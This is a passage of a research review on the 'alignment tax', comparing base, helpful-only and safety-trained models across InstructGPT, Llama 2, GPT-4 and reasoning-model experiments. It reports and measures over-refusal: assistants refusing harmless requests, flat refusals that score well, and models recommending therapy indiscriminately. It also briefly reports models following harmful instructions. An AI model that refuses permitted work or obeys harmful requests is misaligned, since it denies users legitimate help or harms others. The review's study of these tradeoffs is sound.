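*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic paper that reported an "alignment bonus", went further than InstructGPT by training models to be harmless as well as helpful. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn to give harmful replies lower scores.

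Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Small models got worse after RLHF. The 13B and 52B models improved when they saw only the question (zero-shot testing) and stayed about the same when they saw solved examples first. The larger models got worse on only one test, TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capability with "an almost-categorical no" for large models, and suggested that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training.

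The effect of RLHF depended on model size, and a researcher who had only small models would have concluded that RLHF makes models less capable. But the feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so the training data suited the large models better, as the paper points out. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from the data.

In a coding experiment in the same paper, the team applied ordinary conversational RLHF, which involved hardly any programming, to models already trained on Python code. The large models got better at HumanEval and the small ones got worse. The gain was modest, and a code model without RLHF did slightly better still when given a suitable prompt. The gain disappeared when the researchers put buggy code before the question.

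### Why tuning could raise scores

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is often not a good answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced several more writing assignments. InstructGPT, the tuned version, wrote the story. GPT-3 had learned from many stories and could presumably have written one too, but the tuning made the model follow the request.

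On this account, instruction tuning draws out abilities that the base model already has. If so, other ways of making the task clear to a base model should have a similar effect, and they mostly do. A good prompt gave the base model about half of InstructGPT's advantage. RLHF improved Anthropic's large models on questions given alone, but not on questions given with solved examples, which show a base model what kind of answer to give. In the coding experiment, a prompt did slightly better than RLHF.

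One of Bai and colleagues' results fits less well with the idea that RLHF merely makes good answers more frequent. They let their 52B code models attempt each problem up to 100 times and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. If the idea were right, the base model should have caught up after enough attempts, but it never did, at least without a prompt. Later work on reinforcement learning for mathematics has not settled the matter either. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the more problems a base model can solve when given many attempts, the better it does after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training builds on existing abilities. Whether it also added new ones depended on how the researchers had trained the model beforehand.

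If the account is mostly right, the bonus should shrink as tuning continues, because a base model has only a limited amount of hidden ability to draw out. Once the model reliably understands what people are asking for, further training of the same kind adds little, while side effects such as the losses on DROP can continue. A stronger base model would have more hidden ability, so developers could get a similar bonus with each generation. The average return would then stay high indefinitely, even if the last unit of tuning in every generation were a loss.

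### GPT-4's exams and its calibration

By 2023, post-training no longer raised average exam scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF version 74.0 percent, with gains on some exams and losses on others. OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining. Post-training did improve the model's factual accuracy and its adherence to desired behaviour, without lowering its average exam score.

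OpenAI's average showed no alignment tax for GPT-4, but an average can hide losses in a particular field. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the base model with the public version on 14 sets of medical questions and found that the base model scored 3 to 5 percent higher. The paper suggested that better fine-tuning might reduce the tradeoff between safety and accuracy.

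Post-training also made models worse at judging how likely they are to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct about 80 percent of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding, from its work on GPT-4, that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper attributes part of the damage to benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model always does better by guessing.

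The damage to calibration seems to come mainly from instruction tuning, the first stage. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that this stage harmed calibration significantly, and more so the longer it lasted, while later RLHF did little further harm. Adjusting only a small part of the model reduced the harm, so this alignment tax, like InstructGPT's, depends partly on technique.

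Askell and colleagues made good calibration one of their requirements for an honest AI. Tuning that makes a model more useful but less calibrated therefore gives up some alignment in exchange for capability, which is the reverse of the usual alignment tax.

### Base and post-trained models in 2026

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) finds losses almost everywhere, though on a narrow skill. The paper tests six families of models in 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "the points system acts" and "the points system act". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

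For the largest model in each family, post-training lowered the average score from 81.85 to 78.32 percent. The loss ranged from 1.01 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 to 9.47 for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 lost 4.7 points, and the other three families lost between 1.7 and 2.3.

Which languages lose most depends on how one counts. Chen and Jumelet sort them by how much text in each language exists on the web, and the first four columns below give their averages for the six largest models. The raw loss is smallest for the languages with the least text. But the base models barely beat guessing in many of those languages, so they had little to lose. The authors therefore prefer a normalised loss, which divides the points lost by the base model's margin over chance:

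normalised loss = (base score − post-trained score) / (base score − 50)

The last column applies this formula to the averages.

| Amount of web text | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (7 languages) | 97.85 | 94.51 | 3.34 | 7% |
| Large (38) | 93.86 | 89.94 | 3.92 | 9% |
| Medium (20) | 83.21 | 79.00 | 4.21 | 13% |
| Little or none (36) | 65.31 | 62.53 | 2.78 | 18% |

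The group with the smallest raw loss has the largest normalised loss. The same pattern can appear in individual languages. After post-training, the largest Gemma 3 model lost 3.0 points in English, about 6 percent of its margin over chance, and 7.9 points in Hebrew, about 19 percent.

The normalised figure becomes erratic near 50 percent. A model that falls from 52 to 51 percent has lost half its margin above 50 percent. Some of the rarest languages also have very few test items. Tupinambá has nine, so a single answer moves its score by 11 points. These effects may explain why TinyAya, a small multilingual model, has the lowest normalised loss of the six families, 1.4 percent, although it lost twice as many raw points as Qwen 3.5. The raw loss is probably more useful for deciding whether a product still works in Hebrew, while the normalised loss is better for measuring how much of a model's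 knowledge has survived.

These results also weaken the idea that large models avoid the tax. The loss shrank as models grew within the Gemma 3 family, but in Gemma 4 it was 8.6 points for the smallest model and 9.5 for the largest. The developers don't disclose their post-training methods, so outsiders can't tell which part of the process is responsible.

Four of the smaller Qwen models instead scored higher after post-training, one of them by 6 points. But when the researchers put one short sentence before each test item to identify its language, all four base models outscored their post-trained versions. The apparent gain from post-training came from testing the base models without a cue, much as in 2022.

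The measured effect of post-training depends just as much on the form of the question. Post-training lowered the smallest Gemma 4 model's score from 80.9 to 72.3 percent when the test compared sentence probabilities. When the researchers instead asked the model directly which of two sentences was correct, post-training raised its score from 50.2 to 63.1 percent. The model got better at answering questions about grammar, but its probabilities became a worse guide to which sentences were correct. Most customers ask questions and never look at probabilities, so they would notice only the improvement.

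The measured losses may also be too high. Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain text but gave post-trained models the same sentences inside a chat format, so some of the gap could come from the format. They tested only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. The study is good evidence that post-training still has side effects in 2026, but it can't show whether post-training makes a model more or less capable overall.

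### How much of the bonus belongs to safety

All the comparisons so far are between a tuned model and a raw one. In 2021 that was a real commercial choice, since OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3. Today hardly anyone would sell a raw model as an assistant. A developer who skips the next safety measure keeps the bonus from instruction tuning, because its product would still be a tuned assistant, only slightly less restricted.

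It is also doubtful that the bonus came from safety work. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the customer over avoiding harm when the two conflicted. They write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When the prompt asked for respectful language, an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the 175B GPT-3's text at 0.233 and InstructGPT's at 0.196. When the prompt asked for offensive language, the scores were 0.285 and 0.400. With no instruction about tone, the two models scored about the same. The training had made the model more obedient, so whether it also made the model safer depends on who gives the instructions.

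Other researchers were working on instruction tuning without any safety aim. FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions, meant to help models handle new tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and contractors rated the resulting models above raw GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a good prompt. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT to each of these models nearly four times in five, so human feedback added a good deal. But Ouyang and colleagues also note that companies commonly fine-tuned models on human data to improve their products. Without an alignment team, OpenAI would probably have done something similar before long. Whether the timing of RLHF sped up the race is a separate dispute.

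There is also a reasonable case for counting InstructGPT as safety work. The alignment team did it as alignment research, and they saw RLHF as a building block for controlling much more capable systems. On tasks where it had to stick to information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Fewer fabrications make a model both safer and easier to sell, so this gain can't be divided into a safety share and a commercial share.

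Someone who wants to know whether alignment researchers have made AI more capable should count the whole bonus, since they did the work. But a race model is about how a developer's capability changes when it spends more on preventing harm than competition would make it spend anyway. Even a developer indifferent to harm would have wanted a model whose answers people preferred 85 percent of the time. Most of InstructGPT's training therefore belongs in what Jensen and colleagues call X_p, the compute for performance, and its success is almost no evidence about whether X_s, the compute for safety, raises or lowers performance.

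Bai and colleagues' models are better evidence because their training did include a large amount of data on harmful requests, and the large models still matched or outperformed their raw versions. On those tests, any loss from harmlessness training did not outweigh the gains from helpfulness training. There could still be a smaller loss, and detecting it requires comparing the finished assistant with a model trained only to be helpful.

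## Adding harmlessness to a helpful model

When harmlessness training makes an assistant less useful than a helpful-only model, the most common reason is over-refusal, meaning that the assistant refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

### Two goals in one model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how strongly the two goals can conflict. Bai and colleagues trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, changing the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse on the other kind than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is usually the most harmful one, so a reward model trained only on helpfulness keeps picking the harmful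 reply.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned both goals. In the larger models, average accuracy on the two goals rose steeply once the mixture included some of each kind, then stayed nearly level across the middle of the range. Smaller models had a more distinct peak, so a poor choice of proportions lowered their accuracy more. Because the total stayed at 42,000 comparisons, each added harmlessness comparison replaced a helpfulness comparison. The experiment therefore can't separate the damage done by adding harmlessness comparisons from the effect of removing helpfulness comparisons.

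A second experiment used all the data and weighted errors on harmlessness up to ten times as heavily as normal. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5 percent in the 52B model, or about 0.8 and 0.2 percent per unit of added weight. Average accuracy over both goals was higher at a weight of 2 or 3 than at 1, so the first increase in weight was worthwhile for anyone who values the two goals equally.

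The assistants that Anthropic trained with these reward models showed the conflict too. When crowdworkers rated helpfulness alone, they preferred the helpful-only assistant to the combined one, although the combined one was much harder to provoke into harmful replies. The combined assistant did better in a side experiment, where crowdworkers chose it over professional writers 56 percent of the time and chose the helpful-only assistant over the writers 51 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues presume that the writers' prompts differed from the conversations crowdworkers usually have. If so, which assistant did better depended on what people asked.

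Some of the loss in helpfulness came from how Anthropic had collected its data. Many assistants from an earlier stage of the project recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. They had reached unusually high harmlessness scores while their helpfulness could still improve, probably because flat refusals are easy to learn and score well. The crowdworkers had also marked the more harmful of two replies, which taught the assistants what to avoid but not how to handle a harmful request well. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem. Bai and colleagues still thought the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was real and expected that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

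### Llama 2's six doses

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly available models, describes an early experiment on how the amount of safety data affects a chat model. Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety examples therefore made up at most about a tenth of the training data. Two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, scored the answers.

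As Meta added more safety data, the model's average safety score rose markedly and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed level, so the total effect on helpfulness and the effect of each addition were both close to zero. Meta attributed this to the model already having plenty of helpfulness data. Later additions still visibly affected rare cases. For example, the model learned to refuse to write offensive content only once it had half of the safety data.

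False refusals, meanwhile, became more common. Meta first noticed this by chatting with the models, because the helpfulness scores hadn't changed. With all the safety data included, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". With more safety data, the model also responded more cautiously to a prompt about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

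The level helpfulness score is weaker evidence about capability, because a reward model could easily miss a small loss in mathematics or factual knowledge.

### Smaller experiments since 2025

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the amount of safety data and the form of the safe answers. They fine-tuned four raw models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on general instructions together with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. One version of the data trained the models to answer harmful requests with a bare refusal. Another trained them to explain what was wrong with the request, without any phrase like "I can't help with that". The table shows averages across the four models. Its over-refusal figures come from harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones.

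| Safety examples | Bare refusals: harmful requests answered | Bare refusals: harmless requests refused | Reasons only: harmful requests answered | Reasons only: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.6% | 50.8% | 3.4% | 30.0% |
| 512 | 0.8% | 61.3% | 5.4% | 30.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 65.5% | 3.0% | 36.8% |
| 2,048 | 0.5% | 70.3% | 1.9% | 38.3% |

With bare refusals, 1,792 extra examples raised over-refusal by 19.5 percentage points, an average of 1.1 points per hundred. The first step added 4.1 points per hundred, the second 0.8 and the third 0.5. The marginal increase per example therefore fell below the average, whereas in the invented curve each unit of safety effort hurts more than the one before.

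The safety benefit ran out sooner, though. In the first step, the developer accepted more than ten points of over-refusal for each point by which harmful answers fell. The last 1,024 examples added almost five more points of over-refusal and brought almost no gain in safety. A developer that wants a certain level of safety needs to know how much capability it gives up per unit of safety gained:

capability lost per unit of safety = (capability lost per example) / (safety gained per example)

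This ratio can become very large even while the numerator shrinks, because the denominator approaches zero.

The levels in the table are far worse than those of commercial models. Kim and Kim used only 1,024 general examples in the main experiment, so if they kept that number fixed, safety examples made up two thirds of the largest mix. They also counted a harmless request as refused if the answer contained any disclaimer, even when the model went on to help. By the same test, Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 17 percent of the harmless requests, while Kim and Kim's version refused 82 percent after training on 2,048 bare refusals.

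*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples. Over-refusal did not clearly rise or fall as examples were added. The changes below are in percentage points per 200 added examples.

| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Change | Over-refusal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | – | 11.4% | – |
| 800 | 1.85% | −0.90 | 11.4% | 0 |
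| 1,000 | 1.00% | −0.85 | 13.0% | +1.6 |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | −0.15 | 12.0% | −1.0 |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | −0.05 | 12.2% | +0.2 |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | −0.10 | 12.4% | +0.2 |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 0 | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Over the whole range, unsafe answers fell by 2.05 points and over-refusal rose by 0.8. But over-refusal changed by twice that amount between 800 and 1,000 examples alone, so most of its movement may be noise. The pattern in the safety gains is clearer. Unsafe answers fell by 1.75 points with the first 400 extra examples and by another 0.30 with the next 800.

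More safety data can even make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) trained three models on school mathematics and mixed in safety examples to keep the training from making them less safe. With one of the safety datasets, a few examples sharply reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests the model had learned the particular risks in a narrow set of examples too closely. In general, models trained on the safer mixes also refused more harmless requests.

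But a safety score taken straight after training can miss some of the benefit of safety data. Companies that adopt an open model often fine-tune it for their own purposes, which can undo some of its safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that a larger share of safety data did more to preserve safe behaviour through later fine-tuning than to improve it beforehand. A developer that expects others to modify its model would therefore stop adding safety data too early if it looked only at the immediate score.

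### Measuring capability as well as refusals

Few experiments track general capability as the share of safety data changes, and their results disagree. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the usefulness of two 7B models declined gradually as that share grew. At very high shares, the models became noticeably less useful with no meaningful gain in immediate safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) held the safety data at 4,000 examples and added 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. Increasing the general data reduced both the loss of capability and the gain in safety.

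*SAFEPATH* (2025) found a one-time loss of accuracy from safety training. It trained an 8B reasoning model on very small amounts of safety data. The first eight of about 80 examples lowered accuracy on a set of science questions by 1 percent, or about 0.13 percent each, and the rest caused roughly no further loss. The average loss over the full set is about 0.01 percent per example, so a developer that had already trained on the first eight would greatly overestimate the loss from the next one if it used the average.

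These results fit together fairly well if the damage comes mostly from too little general data. Llama 2's helpfulness held steady with at least nine general examples for every safety example. *FalseReject* (2025), a project to reduce over-refusal, uses the same ratio, following earlier work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model that refused half of the harmless test requests when general data made up only 10.6 percent of its safety training. Raising that share to about 48.5 percent fixed most of the problem, though the tests at that stage had only 16 and 34 items. The model still wrongly refused some requests, including ones from people trying to help a friend in crisis, until the developers added more examples of that kind.

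So the slope for ordinary capability seems close to flat when general data is plentiful, and falls when safety data displaces it. A developer with a large budget can avoid much of the fall by paying for more general data and a longer training run. The alignment tax then becomes what Leike calls a development tax, which means extra spending instead of lost performance.

Most of these slopes combine the effect of more data with the effect of more training. Researchers usually keep the same training recipe as the dataset grows, so a model that sees more safety examples also gets more updates. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes this problem in its own experiment, which goes from 100 examples to more than 60,000. Its curve shows what happens when a developer increases both the data and the compute to train on it, but can't isolate the effect of the data.

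Over-refusal is the most consistent drawback, and its size depends on who the users are. If one request in a hundred looks dangerous but isn't, the 19.5-point rise with bare refusals would make the model wrongly refuse an additional 0.2 percent or so of all requests, which most customers would hardly notice. In a toxicology laboratory where a third of requests look dangerous but aren't, it would wrongly refuse an additional 6.5 percent, and the laboratory might well switch to a competitor. These shares are invented, but they show how a model can keep its benchmark scores and still lose particular customers.

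### Better data and larger models

Many researchers think the conflict comes more from crude training data than from anything inherent in safety. Kim and Kim's results support this view. When the models learned to give reasons without a stock refusal phrase, over-refusal was about 20 points lower at the smallest dose and 32 points lower at the largest. Kim and Kim explain that the refusal phrase teaches a model to react to alarming words. Cutting each reason to a single sentence worked about as well, so shorter answers were not the cause. Reasons that named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, reduced over-refusal more than reasons that mentioned only "this kind of behavior".

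The improvement came with a drawback, as the models that learned only reasons answered more harmful requests at every number of safety examples tested, although both rates were low. At 256 examples, the form of the safe answer made little difference to general capability. The average over six standard tests varied by less than 1 point for Llama and by about 1.5 for Mistral. Kim and Kim did not include a model with no safety data in those tests, so the scores can't be used to measure how much the first 256 examples reduced capability.

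Other projects chose their examples more carefully. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that its ordinary approach needed at least 60,000 safety examples for the best safety, and that this many hurt helpfulness. As the number of openly harmful requests in the training data grew, the model kept improving on such requests but stopped improving on implicitly harmful ones. A selected mixture of about 13,000 examples, including 3,000 implicitly harmful ones, gave excellent safety with much less damage to helpfulness. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) added up to 5,000 synthetic examples in which one request mixes several intentions. Helpfulness rose steadily as the number of these examples grew, while more than 97 percent of answers stayed harmless. But the examples taught the model to be helpful as well as safe, so only part of this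 positive return comes from safety training.

Such improvements shift the whole curve, but they don't show that returns stay positive once everyone uses the better data. Over-refusal still rose by 8 points between the smallest and largest doses in Kim and Kim's reasons-only data.

The evidence that larger models suffer less is more mixed. Anthropic's larger reward models handled both goals better, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B model to be about as safe. The smaller model was also worse at avoiding harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. Kim and Kim compared models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with models of 70 or 72 billion from the same families. The larger model answered more of the harmless requests in five of six comparisons, by 2 to 15 points, but in the sixth, with bare refusals, the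 larger Llama did 6 points worse. Removing the refusal phrase from answers that also gave reasons improved the same models by 19 to 27 points, so this change to the data mattered more than a roughly tenfold increase in size.

### Helpful-only versions of current models

The largest developers could measure the effect of harmlessness training directly, because they keep helpful-only versions of their models for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests, some using a helpful-only version, of whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The final model tends to refuse such tasks, which would make it look less capable than it is, so Anthropic took several scores on tasks about known weapons from an earlier helpful-only version. It ran its automated tests on novel weapons with the final model. The two sets of scores come from different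 tasks and different stages of training, so the difference between them would not measure an alignment tax.

In another case, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version remained well below the necessary skill. The fully trained version refused, which shows what it was willing to do but doesn't measure its skill, which may be unchanged.

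SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a closer comparison. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, had access to OpenAI's launch candidate and a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint, with OpenAI's external filters switched off. On a task about getting dangerous DNA past commercial suppliers' screening, the helpful-only version set a record and the launch candidate refused to try. The launch candidate also refused the highest-level planning steps of a protein-design task, but it matched or beat every other model on each step it attempted. That looks more like unwillingness than lost skill, at least in biology.

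After the model's limited release, SecureBio found that it answered 99 percent of safe biology prompts but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90 percent. Claude Mythos 5.1 had a similar profile: it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. One way to reduce over-refusal is to refuse less of everything, but SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which compares many models, found that some are safer without refusing more harmless requests.

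Comparing even a perfectly matched pair would miss some of the performance lost to safety work. Both versions share the same pretraining and much of the later training, so earlier safety work, such as filtering the training text, affects both. The helpful-only version may also have flaws. Anthropic's helpful-only version still sometimes refused dangerous biology tasks, and the company thinks some weaknesses, such as overconfident plans, may be more pronounced in it. Most of these tests cover dangerous subjects, where refusals are intended. The missing comparison is on ordinary programming, mathematics and office work, using two versions that differ only in their harmlessness training.

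## Safety training of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, checking and revising its steps. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone can download and retrain. Academics have used open models like R1 to compare the same model's scores in mathematics and science before and after training it to refuse harmful requests. This comparison is missing for the largest commercial models.

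DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how reasoning training works. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program rewards correct answers, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to them more common. This raised an early version's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The reward does not depend on whether a request is harmful. DeepSeek trained for harmlessness near the end, when the model could already reason well, so the last stage could weaken that ability.

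### The safety tax experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of this sequence, with reasoning training first and safety training second. The researchers downloaded three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1, LIMO and a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. All three descend from Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary assistant whose scores show performance before reasoning training. The researchers then trained each model to imitate safe replies to 1,000 harmful questions, going through the data five times.

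Huang and colleagues tried two sets of replies. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model considers the request in a long chain of thought before declining. They measured safety by asking 1,000 new harmful questions and using a moderation model to count the harmful answers. They measured reasoning with AIME, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 mathematics problems (MATH500). The table gives the results for s1.1 in percent.

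| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training added almost 23 points of accuracy and made harmful answers more than three times as common. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse on all three tests than the assistant it was trained from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. The AIME figures are rough because the test has 30 problems, so a 10-point fall means three more wrong answers.

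For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 1 point, or two questions, and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. It lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points without making the model safer, as harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

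### How far "unavoidable" reaches

Huang and colleagues conclude that, in the training sequence they studied, there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. Even within that sequence, the loss on GPQA ranged from 1 to 23 points depending on the model and the data. They trained only by imitation and say that reinforcement learning might give different results.

DeepSeek kept rewarding correct reasoning during its final stage, but the simplified safety stage in *Safety Tax* contained no reasoning problems. With DirectRefusal, every example trained the model to stop thinking after one sentence. Ordinary assistants also lost more capability when safety data replaced general data, so a large loss here isn't surprising.

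The other half of the result, that reasoning makes a model less safe, has better support. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 models, whose chain of thought can be turned on or off without changing the model's parameters. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every model size tested.

| Size of Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
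|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Both columns describe the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain the gap. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, safety effort is fixed, capability rises and safety falls, as it would if θ were positive. The effect is modest, though, and smaller in the two larger models. The much bigger jump in *Safety Tax* is probably due in part to the fine-tuning itself, since fine-tuning on any subject can weaken earlier safety training.

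### Rewriting the safety data

SafeChain did the least damage to the DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data. Training on text unlike a model's own may pull it away from the habits that make it good at reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this suspicion into a method:

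1. They give the model a chain of thought from an existing safety dataset and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words. They do the same, separately, with the final answer.
2. They discard a rewritten text if it runs past 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) or comments on the task instead of doing it, and put the original text back in its place.
3. They train the model to imitate the resulting examples, with the same settings as for the original data.

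The table shows averages for a 7B version of s1.1, over four tests of reasoning and three of safety.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting cut the loss from 39 points to 9 but lowered safety by about 3 points. With STAR-1, whose examples reason about written safety policies, rewriting recovered only 3 of the 17 points lost. Rewriting also helped with the 32B version of s1.1. DirectRefusal lowered that model's average reasoning score from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original text, but only to 60.1 with the rewritten text.

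Xie and colleagues eliminated the loss when they combined rewriting with QLoRA, a less resource-intensive technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The resulting model scored 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above the starting model, and 98.7 on safety. The comparison run used QLoRA with the original text, but its three safety scores match those of the untrained model to the last decimal. The training apparently had almost no effect, so the run can't show what rewriting added. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) had already reported that a closely related technique avoids the safety tax without rewriting. How a developer updates the model may therefore matter as much as the wording of the data.

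### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Two experiments by Xie and colleagues separate the effects of the amount and the form of safety data, which people often confuse when they discuss the drawbacks of safety. In the first, the researchers increased the original DirectRefusal data from 100 examples to 600, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent, or about 8 points per hundred added examples. In the second, they kept 600 examples and rewrote a growing share of them. Accuracy rose from 29.0 percent with none rewritten to 66.4 percent with all rewritten.

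If C_m(x) is capability after x units of safety training by method m, the first experiment moves along the curve by increasing x, which traces the slope of C_m. The second holds x fixed and switches to a better method n, which shifts the curve and changes capability by C_n(x) − C_m(x). The shift was large enough that the model reasoned better after training on 600 rewritten examples than after training on 100 original ones.

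The numbers are uncertain, because both experiments include a model trained on 600 original examples, but its accuracy is 16.4 percent in one and 29.0 percent in the other. With the higher figure, the slope in the first experiment is about -5.5 points per hundred examples instead of -8, which is still steeply negative.

Most of that loss came with little additional safety. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and the other 990 added 10.2 points. With STAR-1, the score was 98.2 after ten examples and 98.4 after a thousand. But the models trained on ten examples refused around half or more of a set of harmless requests, and Xie and colleagues don't report how well those models reasoned.

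Comparing different methods can easily give a false estimate of the marginal loss of accuracy. In the results for s1.1, SafeChain lowers accuracy by 0.24 points for each point by which it reduces harmful answers. DirectRefusal reduces harmful answers by another 30 points and lowers accuracy by another 24, or 0.79 per additional point. Because the two results come from different datasets, 0.79 is not the marginal loss for either method, and the increase from 0.24 is not evidence that the marginal loss rises.

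An earlier way of shifting the curve needs no new data. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* takes a model's parameters before RLHF (θ₀) and after it (θ₁) and averages them:

averaged parameters = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

At α = 0 the averaged model is the old model, at α = 1 it is the new one, and values in between give up some of the alignment to recover some of the lost skills. Changing α therefore moves the developer along a tradeoff curve between alignment and old skills. But for a given RLHF reward, the averaged models usually kept more of their old skills than models made by stopping RLHF early or by penalizing changes to the parameters, so the curve for averaging lay higher. In the same experiment, on a 3B model, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse as RLHF went on, but common-sense accuracy first improved and then declined.

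s1.1 lost 31 points when its safety training consisted only of a thousand canned refusals, so a race model that used this figure for the effect of safety work on performance would greatly exaggerate the loss. It would also be wrong to assume that further safety work causes no loss under a better method. Training on rewritten data still lowered the score of s1.1's 7B version by between 9 and 16 points when the researchers updated all of its parameters, and nobody has measured how steeply performance falls as the number of rewritten examples grows.

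### Training reasoning and safety together

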